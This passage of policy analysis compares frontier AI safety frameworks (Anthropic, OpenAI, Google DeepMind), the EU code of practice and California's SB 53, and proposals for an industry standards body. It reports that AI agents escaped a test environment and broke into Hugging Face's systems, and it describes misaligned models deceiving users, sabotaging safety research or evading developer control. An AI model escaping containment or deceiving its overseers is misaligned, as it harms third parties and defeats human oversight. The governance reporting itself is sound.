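In the post that introduced the rewrite, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), the company admitted that part of its original plan had failed. It had expected that reaching its thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and it had more powerful models by the time such studies finished.

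Government action had been slow as well, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had imagined for later levels were also beyond any single company. RAND, an American research institute, describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped in those conditions, the least careful would set the pace. The company put it more bluntly in a statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* repeated the statement.

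Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, defended it on different grounds. His main objection was that the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to reach the matching level of security in that time without a pause that might last years. He thought that prospect put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. Everyone involved has a reason to conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if admitting that it has would mean stopping for years.

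Karnofsky also credited the old policy with making many busy teams cooperate on defences against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, to a standard he believed Anthropic would not otherwise have reached. He is hardly a neutral witness, but his account is easier to believe because he admitted he was unsure the result was worth the effort.

### The critics' answer

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and said that abandoning it was right. He objected that Anthropic had benefited from the promise while people believed it. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Zvi Mowshowitz collected Habryka's remarks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), along with an older exchange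 between Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, and a sceptic. Hubinger told the sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it could not have read the document.

The defenders are right that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, since version 1.0 included a procedure for amending it. But Anthropic said in the same document that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test, and its only example of a substantial loosening was a response to imminent global catastrophe. A reader in 2023 could not have guessed that ordinary commercial competition would be enough to loosen the policy. Karnofsky conceded part of this, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was tying itself to the mast, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

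Mowshowitz thought it better to break a promise openly in advance than quietly when it came due, and thanked Anthropic for doing so, but thought the company should still lose some trust. Williams and Freund started out hostile and became more positive. They thought the company could keep the promise and really pause, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

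That comparison slightly understates the value of the escape clause. To use it, Anthropic would have had to announce that AI, including its own, had become dangerous, and to lobby for regulation on that basis. Such an announcement might have been useful. A risk report that reaches the same conclusion on a later page will attract less attention, as Williams and Freund themselves observed.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

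OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

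On paper, OpenAI's clause is tighter than the footnote Anthropic had at the time. It requires an actual release by a rival, whereas Anthropic's required only that a rival be on track to pass a threshold. But unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to campaign for regulation. Outsiders could check only the public acknowledgement, since OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the other conditions.

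Google DeepMind's recent revisions mostly add things. In September 2025 it introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It also extended its safety reviews, previously done only before external launches, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

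Google had less to retract than Anthropic did because it had already written in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This makes it harder to rank companies by their broken promises. A company that promises a great deal and later withdraws half of it may still be promising more than a competitor that hedged from the start and never had to revise its commitments.

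### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

A company can also loosen a promise without editing it, by interpreting it more narrowly. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. Companies had promised public reports in both the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, and those reports usually take the form of model cards.

Google said the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Members of the public were already using the model when she said this. Google published a short card in mid-April, which outside experts criticised for lacking detail, and a fuller one at the end of the month.

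In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models went through rigorous checks, some by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Google can defend itself on the wording, since neither text required a report on the day of release and Google published one about three weeks later. The defence is weaker on the purpose of reporting, because people who rely on a model need the information when they start using it. If the "experimental" label postpones the duty to report, Google controls when the duty begins, since it chooses the label. Anthropic at least published its changes, several of them with a marked-up copy showing every altered line, whereas nobody could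 have found Google's "experimental" exception in advance by comparing two versions of a document.

### Learning or escape

Karnofsky makes a serious argument for judging each change to a company's rules on its merits. AI changes quickly, a rule that looked wise in 2023 may waste effort in 2026, and critics who treat every revision as a betrayal teach companies to promise nothing. But a promise is not needed when the company would have done the right thing anyway. It matters when the company has a strong interest in believing that the rule is mistaken, which is also when its own judgement of the merits is least reliable.

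Both sides could be describing the same revision, so a single change to a framework rarely shows which side is right. Some evidence helps distinguish revisions based on what a company has learned from attempts to escape a commitment.

Timing is probably the best sign of whether a company is revising a rule because it has learned something or because the rule is about to constrain it. Two of Anthropic's revisions look bad on this test. It narrowed the insider rule eight days before it first needed to meet the standard, and it dropped the researcher threshold two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out having reached it. Its withdrawal of the main promise to pause looks better, because it came before any model had required Anthropic to decide whether to pause.

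A company that revises its rules because of what it has honestly learned should tighten some as well as loosen others. Anthropic has done both. It has expanded its duties to report, and must now account for risk more often, cover internal models and, since July 2026, disclose every redaction. But it has reduced its duties to stop almost every time it has revised them. That fits Anthropic's explanation that it is not in a position to stop alone, but it would also fit a company that found stopping would cost it far more money than reporting.

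The Seoul signatories promised to give notice and reasons when they change their approaches, and Anthropic does both fairly well. It keeps a log and gives a reason for most changes, though Williams and Freund found no explanation for why version 3.0 of its policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks. The notice period has become shorter. Version 2.2 required the company to update the public text before a change took effect, while version 3.4 allows it to publish on the same day, which leaves no time for anyone to object.

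Outside approval of policy changes would be the strongest evidence of a real commitment, and no company offers it. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the trust's consent. An update in April 2026 allowed the trust to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, but gave it no veto over the policy. California and the EU now require large developers to have safety frameworks, which gives regulators a say that nobody had under the Seoul commitments.

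Anthropic's old promise to stop unless its safeguards were ready could have influenced the company even though it never paused. Such a promise works best when it leads a company to prepare its safeguards in time, so that no pause is needed. Anthropic did have most of the ASL-3 safeguards in place when it first needed them. For the levels above ASL-3, Mowshowitz said that an extended pause in which Anthropic gave up something important would prove the sceptics wrong, and promised to say so publicly if it happened.

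## Voluntary documents with a law behind them: the EU code and California's SB 53

The White House pledges and the Seoul commitments gave no regulator anything to enforce. In 2025 the EU and California each connected a voluntary text to a law. In the EU, outside experts wrote a code that a company may sign to show that it is obeying the AI Act. In California, each company writes its own safety framework, and SB 53 requires the company to follow it.

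### How the European code works

The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every maker must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the code of practice gives the details.

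Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every maker of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for the few companies with the most advanced models.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, because they can prove compliance with the AI Act by following the code. A company can sign at any time. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", so it has to persuade the AI Office that its own documents and tests are good enough.

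Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. He reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since a company that refuses breaks no rule. But a signature is poor evidence of what a company thinks of the code, because a company that dislikes it might sign to avoid closer scrutiny.

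### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. The Commission's page lists 21 that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also includes Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

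Meta refused to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the AI Act requires. If the code does go beyond the Act, a company could obey the Act and still fall short of the code, and declining to sign would be reasonable. The Commission has confirmed only that the code is an adequate way to comply with the Act, so other ways may also be acceptable. Outsiders will not know whether Meta has found one until the AI Office examines what it did instead.

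Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Google signed the whole code but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. By signing, it gained a ready-made way to show compliance and gave up the freedom to argue for a different one.

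### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for ignoring them. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

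The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. Losing the European market could cost such a company more than the fine.

The AI Office has also gained some capacity to find breaches. It appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts will support its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on someone else's model to report suspected violations by the model's maker. The last channel may prove useful because those companies see more of a model's documentation than the public does.

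The AI Office's first formal step was to send two groups of letters in August 2026. Mondaq dated them 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gave 24 August. One group went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. In the other, which covered safety, the AI Office asked how companies secure their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

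If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. So far these letters are the only enforcement made public, and it is too early to say whether that reflects caution or just the order in which investigations happen. A Commission official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its penalties confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

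Even a letter is a stronger response than the White House or Seoul schemes provide for. Under those schemes, critics of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release could only complain.

### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53. SB 53 became law in September 2025, but only after legislators had weakened it under lobbying from the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

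The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes the legislature's finding that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law's central requirement is that a large developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

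SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

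The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law doesn't set thresholds or prescribe safeguards.

SB 53 requires a developer to write a frontier AI framework if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The computing count includes later fine-tuning, and the revenue count includes the company's affiliates. A developer that meets only the computing threshold has lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about a new model and reporting critical safety incidents, and faces no fine under SB 53.

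Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. Four kinds of conduct can lead to a penalty: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, not reporting an incident, and departing from the company's own framework. The law does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether releasing one model without a promised safeguard would be one violation or several.

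Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A customer, competitor or campaign group that spots a breach can publicise it in the hope that the Attorney General acts. A company may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a violation to the authorities, and they can sue if it does.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify what they claim. In practice, the law relies more on trust than on verification. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. No inspector visits the companies, and no auditor has to confirm that they followed their frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that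 California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

The next table compares the two designs.

| | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed text | Independent experts | Each company |
| Can a company stay out? | Of the code, yes; of the Act, no | Not if it is large enough |
| What the authorities enforce | The duties in the Act | The company's own framework, plus duties to report and not to mislead |
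| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |
| Who enforces | The Commission's AI Office | California's Attorney General |
| Can a company rewrite the text alone? | No | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days |

The last row shows a serious weakness in SB 53. A company can loosen its framework at any time and explain the change up to a month later, which is less notice than Anthropic gives under its own policy. But the framework is binding between revisions, so a company that wants to release a model its rules would block must change the rules publicly or risk a penalty.

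### The first alleged breach

The first accusation came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and announced that this was the first model it was treating as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards the framework requires at that level.

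OpenAI had safeguards against misuse, for example by a criminal who asks the model to steal passwords. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to divert suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put safeguards against misalignment in place before release. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving its users, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

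OpenAI denied breaking the law, telling Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

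Both steps have problems. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it clarified the meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model, when the narrower reading was convenient. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode all concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous. On the second step, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks independently.

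OpenAI's defence still has some merit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that the company applied the High label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. A company that faces an accusation because of a precautionary rating may rate its next model lower. But if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The law's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but its duty to follow the framework has no such exception. If the Attorney General sued over the missing safeguards, OpenAI's sincerity would matter less than how a court interpreted the framework.

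Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may adopt whatever plan it likes and change it at will, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

### The Attorney General's choice of law

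A second allegation about the same framework followed in July 2026, after AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level, which calls for safeguards before development of a model can continue. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached that level for cybersecurity, and Johnston agreed. This charge was more serious than the one in February because it concerned whether OpenAI should have kept developing the models.

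This time, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, around the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

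The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Yet Bonta alleges in the opening pages that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which sounds much like the breach SB 53 was written to punish. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

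The older laws are probably more useful to Bonta than SB 53, which offers the state only a civil penalty. Under the laws he chose, he is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He seeks a penalty of only $2,500 per violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, but a court can count a great many violations. He also doesn't need to persuade a court of what "Critical" means in a document that OpenAI wrote.

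SB 53's incident rules may not fit the Hugging Face attack well either. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of what Bonta alleges might qualify, but he would have to prove it, and no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

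### The incentive to promise less

A law that holds a company to its own written commitments gives the company a reason to keep them vague. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months. If its framework specifies that interval and one round of tests runs three days late, the developer has departed from its framework and could owe up to $1 million. If the framework only promises to test "regularly", the same delay is lawful, and outsiders can no longer tell when the developer is late.

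Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a delay of this kind in 2024. SB 53 makes a company's framework binding, so a company that admits to such a lapse gives the Attorney General evidence against itself. The law could therefore make companies less frank as well as less specific.

There are two reasons to doubt that the effect is large. First, a framework must cover the ten topics, so a company cannot remove everything from it. Second, the fine is small. Gallagher argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that $1 million does little to deter a company that investors value at $730 billion. If she is right, the fine should not push the company to rewrite its policies either. But a company's lawyers may worry less about the fine than about how a formal finding would affect its reputation and its chances in other lawsuits.

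The best evidence that the incentive works comes from Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher described the compliance document as significantly thinner. It sorts risks into tiers but does not attach binding safeguards to them, so the state can enforce only the vague document. Gallagher predicted that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic had made it easy to follow.

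The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and a defender of Anthropic could describe the same facts more favorably. Anthropic removed nothing from its voluntary policy when it wrote the compliance document. If SB 53 had made every sentence of the voluntary policy enforceable, the company might have deleted the ambitious ones. With two documents, a company can keep promising more than the law requires.

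In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its main promise to pause, but the law is a poor explanation for the change. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, since well before the legislature passed the bill. The company also had little legal reason to weaken the document that contained the promise, because only its compliance document had to satisfy SB 53.

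SB 53 also applies to the voluntary policy to some extent, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the company is talking about. Anthropic can abandon a voluntary promise without penalty, but if it falsely claimed to be keeping one, the Attorney General could sue.

Other companies' wording gives weaker support to the idea that the law made promises vaguer, because much of the vagueness predates it. OpenAI and Google both added clauses about their competitors' behaviour in the first half of 2025, before SB 53 passed. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project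 asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had already been running on the new model.

SB 53 might not settle that dispute. It requires a report when a company releases a new or substantially modified model, but it leaves each company to describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

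If companies took the numbers out of their frameworks, outsiders would find it harder to check whether they follow their own rules. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, xAI published a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the rule contained a number, anyone could easily see the problem. Under SB 53 the same release could be a violation, so a cautious lawyer would now advise a company to leave the number out.

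Gallagher wanted someone other than the companies to set minimum standards, independent checks that companies follow them, and promises that are harder to weaken. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the law's lack of prescription may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practice. Gallagher agreed that legislators should not write the technical standards, but didn't think the companies should write them either. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. SB 53 gives no agency the power to set a minimum, so the state would have to get more detail by passing new legislation or suing companies whose frameworks include too little.

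The European code avoids part of this problem because a signatory cannot weaken a text it didn't write. A company that finds the text too demanding has to refuse it publicly, as Meta did, or sign only the part it can accept, as xAI did, which tells outsiders more than a vague framework would. The developers want a larger part in writing the next set of rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic were pressing the EU for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, which they argued could prevent a "race to the bottom".

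## The proposed industry standards body: wide praise and no duty to join

While Google DeepMind and Anthropic were pressing for industry-led rules in Europe, they were also working on a more ambitious plan in the US. During 2026 Google, later joined by OpenAI and Anthropic, developed a proposal for a permanent, industry-funded body that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and perhaps test them before release. In the first version, a federal agency would have supervised the body. According to press reports, the body had been named by late September but did not have a supervisor.

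### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already had a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, five days after they signed the White House pledges, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it exists to identify best practices, advance safety research, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* explained that a company that wants to join must show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint projects.

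The forum can be useful because a member that discovers a new way around a model's safeguards can warn the others without waiting for a law. But its stated aims don't include inspecting or penalising members. TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the forum, and staying out has not kept xAI's models off the market.

### Washington improvises

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to the most capable models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described the arrangement as a light, voluntary review system that officials would create with the companies. Six weeks later officials were still working on the testing standards and hoped to finish by early August, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's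 chief global affairs officer.

In the meantime the government intervened twice. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls within days of their launch, after Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that less capable rival models could do the same. It still had to switch both models off worldwide overnight. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules.

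OpenAI wanted to avoid the same fate, so it agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly after testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies called the government's moves excessive.

These episodes gave developers a selfish reason to want oversight, since a reviewer with published tests and a fixed timetable would be much easier to plan around than an overnight order. That makes their support for a standing reviewer more believable, but the reviewer would only need to be predictable, not strict, to benefit them. TechCentral also pointed out that a standards body would leave Washington's export-control powers intact, so a determined administration could still act outside the agreed process.

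### Google's two versions

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) contained the first detailed design. It proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google based the proposal on private bodies that an industry funds and that write and enforce binding rules, while a government agency supervises them and can veto what they do. One of its examples, the American Medical Association, doesn't fit because it is a voluntary association, and American doctors get their licences from state boards whether or not they belong to it.

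FARO would begin by checking procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an independent auditor would assess once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would also have to attest to FARO that it had followed the framework. Auditors would test the models against technical standards only after FARO had adopted them. At first, FARO would have much the same weakness as SB 53, because it would hold each company to rules the company had written.

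Google also wanted three protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to the findings before a report became final, and the final report would go to FARO in confidence. Together these would leave the public with almost no way of knowing which companies had failed an audit, although each is reasonable on its own because an audit report might help someone attack a model.

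On 14 July Demis Hassabis published a second version under his own name, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a US standards body that would test models itself, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Industry would provide most of the money. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis suggested updating them every quarter at first. He also thought the body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

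Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first share models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". This is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would still be taking part. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, made the proposal sound stricter by reporting the period as at least 30 days.

The plan for compulsory testing is also vague. Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", formalisation "could quickly follow", and a model would then have to pass before its developer could release it in the US. He did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. He named no penalty for a company that took part and then ignored the results. He also did not promise that Google would submit its next model, although he ran Google DeepMind at the time and could have made that offer without waiting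 for anyone else.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme. But he said "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one was essential.

### Who praised it, and for what

Within a week Hassabis had the support of much of the industry, including people who rarely agree with one another.

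| Who | Verdict on the proposal | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Thoughtful" | OpenAI wanted the federal government to lead the testing |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "An important piece from Demis" | Wanted a system that also promotes "innovation and choice" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "A thoughtful framework overall" | Called it a starting point for discussions |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | "Excellent" | His chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block models |
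| David Sacks, former White House AI adviser | Had merit | Preferred it to direct government regulation |

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box also endorsed the idea, according to Kahn. Clark went further than most and spoke for others, writing that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" that third parties should test AI systems, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. In the remarks the press quoted, nobody offered money, a model to test or a date for joining.

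The praise for the proposed body was an endorsement, not a commitment. Altman made a commitment two months later, when he responded to Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access by writing that OpenAI "will do the same". People can check whether OpenAI has let the evaluators in, whereas calling Hassabis thoughtful promised nothing they could check.

The body did not exist yet, so everyone could praise the version they preferred. Sacks liked it as an alternative to government regulation, whereas Bengio would accept it only as a route to mandatory rules. OpenAI's praise was especially weak. Lehane called Hassabis's ideas "thoughtful", but wrote in the same statement that democratic governments, "not solely" frontier labs, should make the critical decisions, and that the federal government should lead the testing through its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

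Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and his company argued that each developer should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA, the model for the proposal, is a private non-profit body funded by brokerage firms, but its power comes from federal law. Almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public has to join. FINRA must file its rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which approves the most important ones and can change or remove any of them. FINRA's staff examine its members, and its disciplinary panels can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm generally cannot keep dealing with the public, but it can appeal to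 the SEC and then to a federal court.

The SEC's role also keeps FINRA constitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not constitutionally make that decision alone.

Hassabis's first phase kept the industry funding, the federal oversight and a board with outside experts, but left out compulsory membership and penalties. The later phase would come close to compulsory membership, since a developer would need a pass to sell in the US. Kahn overstated the case in writing that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. A 2005 law gave the federal energy regulator a similar role over the industry body that sets reliability standards for the power grid. But no agency has such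 a role over AI, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to give an AI standards body FINRA's powers.

Even with those powers, FINRA has many critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers "restricted" as a warning to investors, it labelled none. Using public records, the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the gap is large.

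### The supervisor drops out

In July the federal version seemed to have a real chance. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the new body running by the end of the year.

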